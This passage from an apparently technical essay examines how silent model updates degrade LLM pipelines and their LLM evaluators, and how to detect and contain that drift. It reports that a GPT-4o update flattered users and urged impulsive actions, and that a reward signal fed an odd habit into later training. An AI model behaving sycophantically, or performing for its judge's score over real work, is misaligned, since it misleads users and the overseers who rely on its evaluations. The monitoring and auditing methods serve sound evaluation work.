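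The timing of the three changes helps explain why the complaints were confusing. The lower effort setting and the caching bug overlapped for twelve days, and then for most of a week in April none of the changes was active. A regular user could have seen Claude Code get worse, recover and get worse again. Another user, who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle, might have noticed nothing until April 16, when the brevity instruction and a new model were introduced on the same day. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Nearly seven weeks passed between the first change and the last fix.

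Anthropic reports that it later reran its code review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the caching bug "when provided the code repositories necessary to gather complete context", while the older Opus 4.6 did not. Press coverage repeated this result, but it concerns one bug, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or a result for Opus 4.7 without the extra repositories. It's therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the code it had access to.

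The incident supports premise 1, that stages change, and shows that they can change while the model stays the same. The caching bug also supports premise 2, that changes spread, because deleting text from the context altered what later model calls did. There is no sign of premise 3, a shared change that includes the evaluator. Anthropic's tests missed the effect of the brevity instruction because they were too narrow, not because they had drifted, and a broader set revealed it as soon as the company ran them. The incident offers only limited support for premise 4, that the score need not fall, by showing that fixed tests can miss some problems.

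### Serving faults, August to September 2025

An earlier incident shows how a fault in the servers can escape evaluation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made some of Claude's responses worse:

- From August 5, a routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers.
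- From August 25, a faulty setting occasionally made models produce very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The Opus 4.1 fault that Willison reported appears to be part of this.
- From late August, a compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

The compiler bug was older, but a workaround from December 2024 had hidden it. Anthropic removed the workaround after fixing what it believed was the underlying problem. This exposed the bug, so a correct repair led to worse output, much as better distance estimates made some car detectors worse in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

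Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation mainly because they were noisy and because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Suppose a corrupted token puts a syntax error into a program, and the model corrects it after the program crashes. A benchmark that checks only the final program records a success, though a user would have waited longer for it. In the repair model, a high recovery rate hides a rise in the error rate from anyone who scores only the outcome.

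The share of affected traffic was also small. Even if a benchmark had sampled live requests at random and every misrouted answer had been wrong, misrouting 0.8% of requests could have lowered the score by at most 0.8 points. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they can catch routing errors that tests on separate servers would miss.

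The harm was also uneven, which an average does not show. If a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many, while other users reported normal performance. Complaints began in early August, Anthropic began investigating late in the month, and most of the fixes followed between September 2 and 16. Privacy rules slowed the work by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

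These faults are strong evidence for premise 1, since requests to the same model name got different responses for reasons no customer controlled. Anthropic's account doesn't cover how the bad responses affected later stages of anyone's pipeline, so it adds little on premise 2. It also doesn't report any change to an evaluator. As in the Claude Code incident, the tests weren't sensitive enough to detect the problem.

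### When users complain and the checks find little

When users complain of a decline that the metrics don't show, the metrics aren't always wrong. In autumn 2025, users reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a team spent a week testing possible causes and found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made answers switch language partway through affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

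The team also found that Codex users had connected more tools and that more sessions ran long enough to need compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance falls as compactions accumulate. Some of the decline users noticed may therefore have come from harder conditions rather than from drift. But this explanation relies partly on the company's own evaluations, and Anthropic's evaluations also showed no problem at first in two incidents that turned out to be real.

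### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's tests of a GPT-4o update missed a fault, and the faulty version did better than the old one in one of them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

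Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good. An A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because users in the trial seemed to like it.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which probably contributed to the problem. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce responses that reward signals rate highly. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal could encourage sycophancy. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how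 the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The A/B test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and how often they used the product. Because training and testing shared a standard, a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on the test. The market-research team would have the same problem if it tuned its synthesiser on client ratings and then asked clients which version they preferred. Clients may well prefer a report that oat milk is booming in Portugal to one with the caveat that the figure covers all plant-based milks.

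Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, drawing on New York Times reporting, says the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against the release. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said users of this version were also more likely to come back daily. In both accounts of the warning, people had noticed something the metrics did not show, and OpenAI gave the metrics more weight.

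The incident supports premise 1 and is the best real example of premise 4, because a worse model scored better on a measure of quality. It provides no evidence on premise 2, since the fault lay in ChatGPT's own answers rather than in a later stage that used them. It doesn't support premise 3 either, because there is no indication that the users in the trial or the offline tests had changed. The model had moved towards what one of its evaluators already rated highly, as in Chen and Pan's experiment with a frozen image judge.

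### The nearest case to joint drift

No public incident report appears to document a planner, an executor and an evaluator drifting together. The nearest case comes from a customer affected by Claude Code's brevity instruction. Bob is an autonomous agent that runs mainly on Claude Code and publishes a blog about its own work. Each of its sessions gets a grade based largely on what the session accomplished, and a separate score from a language model that reads the transcript. Bob, in *I Was Running Broken AI for 5 Days*, compares the two:

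| Period, April 2026 | Sessions | Outcome grade | Judge's score | Deliverables per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 8–15 | 84 | 0.712 | 0.604 | 11.6 |
| April 16–20 (brevity instruction) | 171 | 0.655 | 0.716 | 6.1 |
| April 21–23 | 51 | 0.640 | 0.730 | 6.2 |

The judge's score rose by 19% while the outcome grade fell by 8%. No alert was set on the grade, and the problem was noticed only when Anthropic published its account. This looks like masking, but the data can't show that the brevity instruction caused it. Neither measure recovered after Anthropic removed the instruction. Opus 4.7 was also released on April 16, and the figures combine all Opus sessions, so the new model's effect can't be separated from the instruction's. The mix of tasks may also have changed. The overall grade fell by 0.057, but of three categories of work, one fell by 0.059 and the other two by only about 0.02.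 Unless some other category fell much further, a change in the mix accounts for part of the decline.

Someone may also have swapped or retuned the judge in mid-April, as Bob suspects, and a swap could be enough to explain the rise. Bob's *Your Agent Scores Are Incomparable* reports an average alignment score of 0.53 from one judge and 0.69 from another, although they graded different sessions and some of the gap may reflect differences in the work. The records can't settle the matter because they included the name of the judge's model but not the version of its rubric or the route by which the system called it, as Bob explains in *Why Judge Scores Need Provenance* (2026). Bob fixed this on April 18, midway through the period in question.

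Neither of Bob's explanations would make this joint drift. If the judge stayed the same and gave short transcripts higher scores, it was biased but didn't drift. If Bob's system switched judges that week, the agent and its evaluator changed at the same time but for unrelated reasons. The records also contain no separate measure of planning. They do support premise 4, because a judge's score rose while a measure of completed work fell.

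A grader and a model can also reinforce each other over rounds of training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing those words above other answers to the same problem. The habit spread to responses without the personality, and some of the models' own outputs went back into training data. OpenAI noticed the rise in November 2025 but started training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause. Occasional mentions of goblins do little harm, and although the grader's scores shaped the model, OpenAI doesn't report that the grader itself changed.

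The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that joint drift is rare, because companies investigate their own products, not the evaluators that customers build on top of them. The Claude Code changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. If a team ran every stage through the SDK, including the evaluator, all the stages could have changed at once in spring 2026, whereas an evaluator that called the API directly would have stayed the same. Either team would have needed inputs saved for each stage from before March to find out which had happened.

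## How to tell a worse pipeline from a changed evaluator

In the earlier example, the market-research dashboard stayed at 80% after the model behind the alias changed, even though the share of good drafts fell from 80% to 70%. The team could have found the drop by scoring drafts from both the old and new pipelines with both the old and new evaluators.

### The four-way comparison

With the error rates from that example, the four pass rates are:

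| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old pipeline's drafts | 80% | 85.6% |
| New pipeline's drafts | 72.5% | 79.9% |

The dashboard showed only the top-left and bottom-right figures. Within a column the evaluator is the same, so a drop must come from the drafts. The drop is 7.5 points under the old evaluator and 5.7 under the new one. Within a row the drafts are the same, and the new evaluator passes more of them, by 5.6 points for the old drafts and 7.4 for the new ones.

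Neither column shows the full ten-point fall, because Youden's J is only 0.75 for the old evaluator and 0.57 for the new one.

To make the comparison, the team needs the old drafts, the questions, and anything else the evaluator read. The new pipeline should answer the same questions, because harder questions could also explain the drop. Yang and colleagues also recommend saving the evaluator's raw replies and recording whether the code could parse them. In one of their own experiments, two judges debated which of two answers was better, and the code counted a first reply it couldn't parse as a vote for answer A. They hadn't logged how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the change in verdicts came from the debate.

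The old evaluator also has to be available, and it may not be if the provider has retired the model. Losing it is less serious than losing the drafts, because the team can still score the saved drafts with the new evaluator, fill in the right-hand column and see the 5.7-point fall there.

Testing organisations have long checked whether human grading has changed over time. NAEP, the national school assessment in the United States, gives current scorers some responses from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the original ones. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* reports the results for nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012 that were rescored in 2020. But Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, point out that the usual statistical tests for such comparisons assume the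 wrong sampling model.

### When the comparison fails

If neither evaluator can detect a fault, all four pass rates stay the same however common the fault becomes. Omissions, such as the oat-milk report's missing caveat, are a particular risk. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors. Every system missed the same seven, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake.

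The comparison can also fail if the old evaluator makes different errors on the new pipeline's drafts. Suppose the new model's bad drafts are more convincing, and the old evaluator passes 45% of them instead of 20%. The bottom-left figure is then 80%, so the old evaluator's column shows no fall.

Whether an evaluator's error rates carry over can depend on the subject. In Fiedler's study, a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had almost the same J for both models' answers in maths (0.64 and 0.67) but not in biology (0.18 and 0.53). To find out whether its own evaluator's error rates carry over, the market-research team would need people to label some drafts from each pipeline.

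### Monitoring with anchor items

The four-way comparison is most useful when the team knows that something has changed. But aliases and serving software can change without notice, so a team may also want a check that runs all the time. In *Who Drifted*, published in June 2026, Yitao Li proposes one based on an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already scored. It works as follows:

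1. Before monitoring starts, the current judge scores every anchor. The average difference between its scores and the human ones is the baseline.
2. During monitoring, software picks an anchor at random at regular intervals and has the current judge score it again.
3. After each of these scores, the software updates its evidence that the judge has become more lenient or stricter.
4. A separate monitor watches the scores on live work for a fall.
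5. If the live monitor raises an alarm first, the software waits for a set number of items before it attributes the fall to the pipeline. If the anchors also raise an alarm in that time, it attributes the fall to the judge.

The anchors and their human scores never change, so any shift in the judge's results on them comes from a change in the judge or from chance, not from a worse pipeline.

For the evidence in step 3, Li puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge gives an anchor $y$ and people gave it $h$, the gap is

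$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

A gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the people agree. The evidence that the judge has become more lenient, after $n$ anchor scores, is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - g_0)\big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gap for the $i$-th anchor score, $g_0$ is the baseline gap, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of a bet, which the software chooses using only earlier results. The evidence for a stricter judge uses the same formula with the sign of $(g_i - g_0)$ reversed.

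$W$ is the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting that the judge has become more lenient. With a baseline gap of 0.5 and a bet of 0.8, if people scored an anchor 0.6 and the judge now scores it 0.9, the gap is 0.65 and the gambler's money grows by 12%. If the judge scores it 0.5, the gap is 0.45 and the money shrinks by 4%.

As long as the judge stays the same, each bet is fair and the gambler's expected money remains 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. An evaluator with a single grade needs two such bets, one in each direction, so the total risk of a false alarm at 20 is at most 10%. This limit holds however often the team looks at the evidence and however long the monitor runs.

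### Why repeated ordinary tests give false alarms

An alternative is a z-test, which compares the recent average gap with the baseline and raises an alarm if chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. That 5% applies to a single test, so if the market-research team ran the test on a fresh sample every week, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within 12 weeks.

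Li ran a z-test on a rolling window of results after every anchor score. When nothing had changed, this test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs, compared with 2 of 60 runs for the betting method. Li calls the repeated z-test the industry default but cites no survey. A team that tests less often would get fewer false alarms. A more careful conventional test kept false alarms to 8%, but it detected a small real change in the judge in only 8% of runs.

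### How well the anchors work

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries. Each run passed 1,200 items through the monitors, with a change after item 300. In one experiment, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. Li calls this a silent version bump, but it is also a switch to a smaller kind of model. The table shows in how many of 60 runs the monitors detected the switch.

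| Anchors | Frequency of anchor scoring | Detected, answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 4 | 4 |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 37 | 23 |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 60 | 50 |

The number of anchors and the frequency of scoring changed together, so the table doesn't show how much a larger anchor set would help by itself. When the judge scored an anchor every 20 items, it did so only about 45 times after the change, compared with 180 times at the highest frequency.

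Even with 200 anchors, the typical run on assistants' answers needed about 500 items to detect the change. At 50 reports a week, the market-research team would wait ten weeks. But those 500 items involved only about 100 anchor scores. Anchors don't have to wait for client requests, so a team with little traffic could score them far more often.

In one experiment, Li made the scoring prompt stricter by telling the judge to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided between two. This can look like a worse pipeline because the live monitor also receives the stricter scores. Li's method was much better at identifying the cause with a longer waiting window. With a window of 50 items, it attributed the change to the judge in 91 of 120 runs on assistants' answers. With 300 items, it did so in 110 runs and attributed the change to the pipeline in the other ten. On summaries, where the strict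 prompt lowered scores more, all 120 verdicts were correct at the longer window.

Calling these results "correct" is generous, because in half of the runs the live work had also got worse. Li's method returns "judge" when both have changed, since the live scores can't be trusted until someone has checked the new judge. After a "judge" verdict, the team still has to find out whether the pipeline has changed too, for example with the four-way comparison.

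A slow anchor check can be misleading. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores and used only 50 anchors, scored every 20 items. Although only the judge had changed, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the pipeline in 48 of 60 runs. The live monitor had usually raised an alarm long before the anchor check did.

The method was also less reliable at finding real declines in the live work. With the judge unchanged and 200 anchors, it detected 41 of 60 declines in assistants' answers and 56 of 60 in summaries. Li made these declines hard to find by confining them to one topic and one scoring criterion, where a cheaper judge that scored every item gave bad work high marks.

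Using that cheaper judge, and the expensive one on only a sample, cost about 0.64 times as much as having the expensive judge score every item. The anchors accounted for 0.20 of this. The longer waiting window raised the total to about 0.7, and a version that cost only 0.21 missed most of the declines in live work. These figures exclude the cost of the human labels, which came with the datasets.

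### Why an alarm for falling scores is not enough

Li's live monitor raises an alarm only when scores fall, so a judge that becomes more lenient can't trigger it. In the experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method never wrongly blamed the pipeline, but Li acknowledges that this was partly guaranteed because the monitor ignores rising scores.

Such an alarm can also miss masking. The team can still use the anchors to detect the evaluator's change, but only if it tests for scores that are too high as well as too low. Many teams would see no reason to investigate a rising pass rate.

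### Auditing a new evaluator before adopting it

When a team plans to change its evaluator, it can test the new one in advance. Zhang and Yang turned their three kinds of change into an audit. The old and new judges score the same anchors several times, and the team works through the table from the top:

| Question | Answer is yes if | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge stopped distinguishing between items? | More than half of its scores are the same, or good and flawed items are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use it |
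| Has the order of the items changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each does with its own second scoring | Rescore the old items, or keep the old judge |
| Have the scores merely shifted? | More than 10% of items cross the pass mark | Calibrate |

Their estimate of about 200 calls is lower than the 288 in their own trials, where each judge scored 48 anchors three times. They later estimated that about 24 anchors are enough for a judge that works properly, as long as the team deliberately includes both good and flawed items. When they picked eight anchors at random, 62% of the selections lacked either good items or flawed ones, so the two could not be compared.

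After fixing the thresholds, they tested the audit on two replacements that hadn't been used to set them, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro. In both cases, the audit's recommendation was to calibrate. They checked the GPT recommendation on a wider pool of 220 proposals, where calibration cut the share of changed pass decisions from 33% to 19%.

But these trials didn't use the test for a changed order. Zhang and Yang later calculated the figures needed for that test on the GPT pair. The rank correlation between single scorings was 0.85 across versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 within each version. Following the table literally would therefore have meant rescoring instead of calibrating, both for this pair and for the Qwen and Gemma upgrades in their main study. Almost any real difference between two judges will push their agreement slightly below each judge's agreement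 with itself, so without a margin for small differences, the audit will probably lead to rescoring nearly every time.

The test for lost distinctions also needs adapting for a pass/fail evaluator. The market-research evaluator normally passes 80% of drafts, so more than half of its verdicts are the same even when it works well. The team could instead compare how often it passes the good anchors with how often it passes the bad ones.

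### How many drafts a team needs

A real fall can be too small to see in the number of drafts that a team samples. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* gives a standard formula for the number required, which Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to public leaderboards. For two pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is

$$N = \frac{7.85\,\Big(p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

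The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The correlation $\rho$ measures how much the two pipelines tend to pass and fail the same questions. If the two periods use different questions, $\rho$ is 0.

To see a fall from 80% to 75% with different questions, the team needs

$$N = \frac{7.85\,(0.16 + 0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}091$$

drafts from each period. The formula also works in reverse, to find the smallest change that a given sample can detect, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. With 100 drafts from each period, the pass rate would have to fall by about 18 points.

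An imperfect evaluator makes matters worse because it shrinks the visible fall. These are the numbers for the running example, in which the true quality falls from 80% to 70%:

| Who scores the drafts | Visible change | Drafts needed from each period |
|---|---|---|
| People who make no mistakes | 80% to 70% | 290 |
| The old evaluator | 80% to 72.5% | 500 |
| The new evaluator | 85.6% to 79.9% | 690 |
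| The old evaluator, then the new one | 80% to 79.9% | 2.5 million |

In the last case, more data would not help, because with 2.5 million drafts the team would learn only that the pass rate had fallen by a tenth of a point.

The team needs far fewer drafts if both pipelines answer the same questions. Many questions are easy for both or hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the team compares the results question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons generally, because they give more statistical power at no extra cost. For the fall from 80% to 75%, the formula gives:

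| Correlation between the two pipelines' results | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,091 |
| 0.5 | 547 |
| 0.7 | 330 |

With a correlation of 0.5, about 62 of the 547 questions would go from pass to fail and about 35 from fail to pass. The evidence comes entirely from the difference between those two numbers. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15.

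Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that gives only half the number of questions needed. It applies the discount for pairing to the variance of one model's results instead of the variance of the difference, so the team would think it needed about 273 questions instead of 547. Even the correct formula can give too low a number if questions come in groups that tend to pass or fail together, such as several from one client about one country. When Kotawala allowed for such groups, the number of rankings between neighbouring models that the benchmark MMLU-Pro was too small to support rose from four of nine to six.

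The market-research dashboard team can't currently use pairing because clients ask new questions each week. To use it, the team would have to save a few hundred questions and rerun them through each new version of the pipeline.

Correcting a pass rate for the evaluator's errors takes human labels, and the number needed has to be calculated separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example in which about 200 labelled items, half good and half bad, are enough to estimate quality to within five points. For the new evaluator in the running example, the same number of labels gives a margin of about 6.5 points either way, even if the evaluator scores unlimited drafts.

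It would be better for the anchor set to have a higher proportion of bad drafts than ordinary traffic does. If the team labelled 200 of the old drafts at random, only about 40 would be bad. The old evaluator would pass about 8 of those and the new one about 16, so the evidence for most of the masking would rest on a difference of about 8 drafts.

### Old anchors and unusual cases

Anchors can become outdated when the human standard changes. Suppose the market-research team decides that reports may no longer use sales figures more than two years old, and edits the rubric to match. The evaluator will now reject some anchors that people once passed. The monitor will correctly report that the evaluator has become stricter, but the old labels on those anchors are now wrong. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time.

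*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system that uses fresh human labels to check its LLM judge. Each week, people review about 300 new explanations, with extra weight on newly added titles. The sample includes explanations that the judge approved, sent for revision or rejected. Throughout a large online test, the judge stayed within the range of human agreement, so the team never had to retune it.

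Fresh samples stay close to current work, but they make changes harder to trace. If agreement drops, the cause could be a change in the judge, the items or the people who labelled them. The recommendation team also adds its weekly labels to the data it uses to tune the judge, and a judge may do better on items that influenced its prompt than on other work. It is safer to keep some old anchors out of all tuning, and to have the same evaluator score both sets whenever new anchors replace old ones.

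Anchors can also give a wrong estimate of how much the judge has changed, as they did for Gemma and GPT-5.5 in Zhang and Yang's study. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, only 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, compared with a third of the wider pool. Li's anchors combine all topics, so they are slow to reveal a change in the judge on just one topic.

This weakness is especially serious for joint drift. If the market-research team chose its anchors in June, the old model wrote them. Suppose the alias then switches every stage to a model that favours its own drafts. The new evaluator may score the anchors just as before but score the new synthesiser's drafts too highly. To detect this, people would have to label some of the new drafts.

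### Faults that people miss too

All these methods treat human labels as correct, but people can miss the same faults as the evaluator. A labeller who sees only the oat-milk draft, and not the trade association's page, is no more able than the evaluator to notice the missing caveat.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in AI-written research may be unusually hard for people to spot. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, and the volume of AI-written work may leave them less time to check it. The paper discusses only research and doesn't measure how often labellers fail, but its argument could apply equally to market reports.

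Anchors can reveal a changed judge even when their labels are wrong. If people wrongly passed an anchor in June and the judge passed it too, the mistake is part of the baseline and doesn't trigger an alarm by itself. But if a better judge later rejects the anchor because of the fault, the judge's score moves away from the human label, and the monitor counts the improvement as evidence that the judge has become too strict.

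The team could delete caveats from good reports itself, so that it knows which reports are faulty without relying on labellers to notice. These planted omissions may be easier or harder to detect than the pipeline's own, so the team would still need some real drafts, and labellers who can read the sources.

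## How to keep a change from spreading

The market-research team can control when each stage switches to a new model and how far a bad output spreads through the pipeline, though it can't stop providers from updating their models. The main measures counter different premises.

| Measure | Premises it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning model versions | 1 and 3 | Forced upgrades when versions retire |
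| Replacing one stage at a time | 3 and 4 | Extra test runs, temporary mismatches |
| Contracts between stages | 2 | Writing and maintaining tests |
| Consistency checks in ordinary code | 2, 3 and 4 | Someone has to state the rules |
| Small steps with voting | 2 | Three or more model calls per step |
| Returning to where a run went wrong | 2 | A separate detector, and people for the hard cases |

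### Pinning

The team can stop the model's weights from changing by replacing its alias with a fixed version in all four stages, a code change that takes minutes. Memory, tools, prompts and the provider's software can still change. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Anthropic tells customers that if a fixed version starts behaving differently, the most likely cause is an update to the serving software.

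Providers also retire pinned versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on November 30, 2026, 61 days after the announcement and 14 months after the date in its name. Requests to it now fail, which is easy to notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises six months' notice for most models and three for specialised variants, but warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks.

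Pinning every stage to the same model version only postpones the joint change, because all the stages must switch when that version is retired. A team can avoid this by giving the evaluator a version with a different retirement date. For example, Anthropic lists June 30, 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Sonnet 5 and September 28, 2027 for Sonnet 5.5.

### Replacing one stage at a time

If the team upgrades the planner, executor and synthesiser first and the evaluator later, the two changes in the four-way comparison show up separately, whereas a same-day switch would hide both. The worse drafts first lower the pass rate to 72.5%, and the new evaluator then raises it to 79.9%.

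Upgrading the first three stages one at a time also shows which of them caused the drop. Testing the old pipeline and three successive versions on the earlier example's 547 paired questions takes about 2,200 runs.

A half-upgraded pipeline can also do worse than either the old or the new one. In Goyal and Ray's memory experiment, switching only the reader lowered accuracy, while switching both reader and writer raised it. A team that judged the upgrade by its first step would have rejected it, so it makes sense to test the complete new pipeline offline as well. The case for staging rests on reasoning like this, since none of these studies compared a staged upgrade with a same-day switch.

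### Contracts between stages

Pinning gives a team time to test the next version before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy*, from April 2026, proposes a procedure with three parts:

- A production contract sets measurable requirements for the model's output.
- A test suite groups prompts by type of risk, so that a gain in one group can't hide a loss in another.
- A compatibility gate holds back the update for review if any group misses its requirement.

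In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format all its structured output correctly and produce no security violations.

The researchers tested seven Claude models by hand, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts and ran each three to five times in the web interface. Database and login code stayed stable across models, but structured output often changed. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra fields, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the researchers took as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

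The study shows that such tests can find differences that matter to a program, but it doesn't show that the gate makes good decisions. The researchers set their thresholds by intuition, and with so few runs the gate can both pass faulty updates and block harmless ones. A model that breaks the format one time in five will still pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. And if 1% of outputs have always failed, a rule that allows no failures in 125 runs will block 72% of updates that change nothing.

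The study tested models on their own, but the same idea works between stages. The market-research team could require the executor to give every figure a link, a date and a list of the products it covers. Code can reject a note with an empty field, so the caveat about plant-based milks no longer depends on the executor's writing habits. But the code can't check whether the entry is true, and the synthesiser could still leave out the caveat unless a similar rule applies to the draft.

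Contracts also need upkeep. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends running evaluations on every change and adding to the test set over time. It's safer to keep the tests in the team's own files, since OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation platform to shut down on November 30, 2026.

### Consistency checks without another model

Each stage can meet its own contract while the stages' outputs contradict each other. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example with four models. Each model is given a different sector and estimates the chance that the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup in 2026 will come from it. The four sectors cover every possibility, so the estimates should add up to 1, but no model sees the other sectors, and the total is 2.5.

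In the main experiment, a program divided related forecasting questions at random among four smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Across 1,876 trials, the combined answers broke the rules of probability in 33% to 94% of cases, depending on how the questions were related. Part of the inconsistency remained when separate runs of a single model answered all the questions, so using one model for every stage doesn't fully prevent it.

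Kotawala's repair replaces the estimates with the nearest set of numbers that obeys the rules. If $m$ outcomes should add up to 1, it usually just subtracts an equal share of the excess from each:

$$p_i' = p_i - \frac{\sum_j p_j - 1}{m}$$

A slightly longer calculation handles cases where this would make a number negative. The repair takes about a millisecond and needs no model call. The table compares it with three other remedies on questions whose answers should add up to 1.

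| Method | Average inconsistency | Still above 0.05 | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.214 | 86% | |
| Give each model search results | 0.283 | 87% | 67% |
| Show each model the full set of outcomes | 0.066 | 53% | 17% |
| Have another model combine the answers | 0.028 | 15% | 7% |
| Calculated repair | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The second and third rows come from 30 sets of questions and the others from 100. The comparison also favours the calculation, because the program received the exact rule while the models had to work it out from text. A planner built on a frontier reasoning model also removed the inconsistency in all 200 of its trials, but it used about 6.7 calls per question instead of one.

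A repair that makes numbers consistent can still leave them wrong. Suppose the oat-milk report gives four groups of sellers 40%, 35%, 30% and 20% of the market, and the 30% should be 5%. The repair subtracts 6.25 points from each share so that they add up to 100%. Kotawala proves that this kind of repair can't increase the total squared error if the true values obey the rule, and here the error falls by a quarter. But the repair also makes the three correct figures wrong. For a client's report, it would be better for a failed check to stop the draft and send the executor back to the sources.

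A check written in ordinary code doesn't change when a provider updates a model, so it can't drift along with the executor on the faults it covers. But it can only check rules that someone has stated in advance, and most sentences in a market report don't follow such rules.

### Small steps with voting

A team can also run each step several times and choose the answer by vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that does this. It solved a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made no mistakes.

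Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, proposed a single move. The prompt contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted.

If each answer is right with probability $p$, errors are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins by a margin of $k$ votes is

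$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For the 20-step run from the earlier arithmetic, a margin of three votes makes a large difference:

| Accuracy per answer | Runs that succeed without voting | Runs that succeed with voting |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 36% | 99.7% |

The two-point drift now costs almost nothing. At 97% accuracy, voting takes about 3.2 calls per step.

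MAKER's success depended on conditions that many tasks don't meet:

- Someone has divided the task into small steps and supplied the strategy.
- A program can tell when two answers are the same.
- On every step, the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one.
- Repeated calls rarely make the same mistake.

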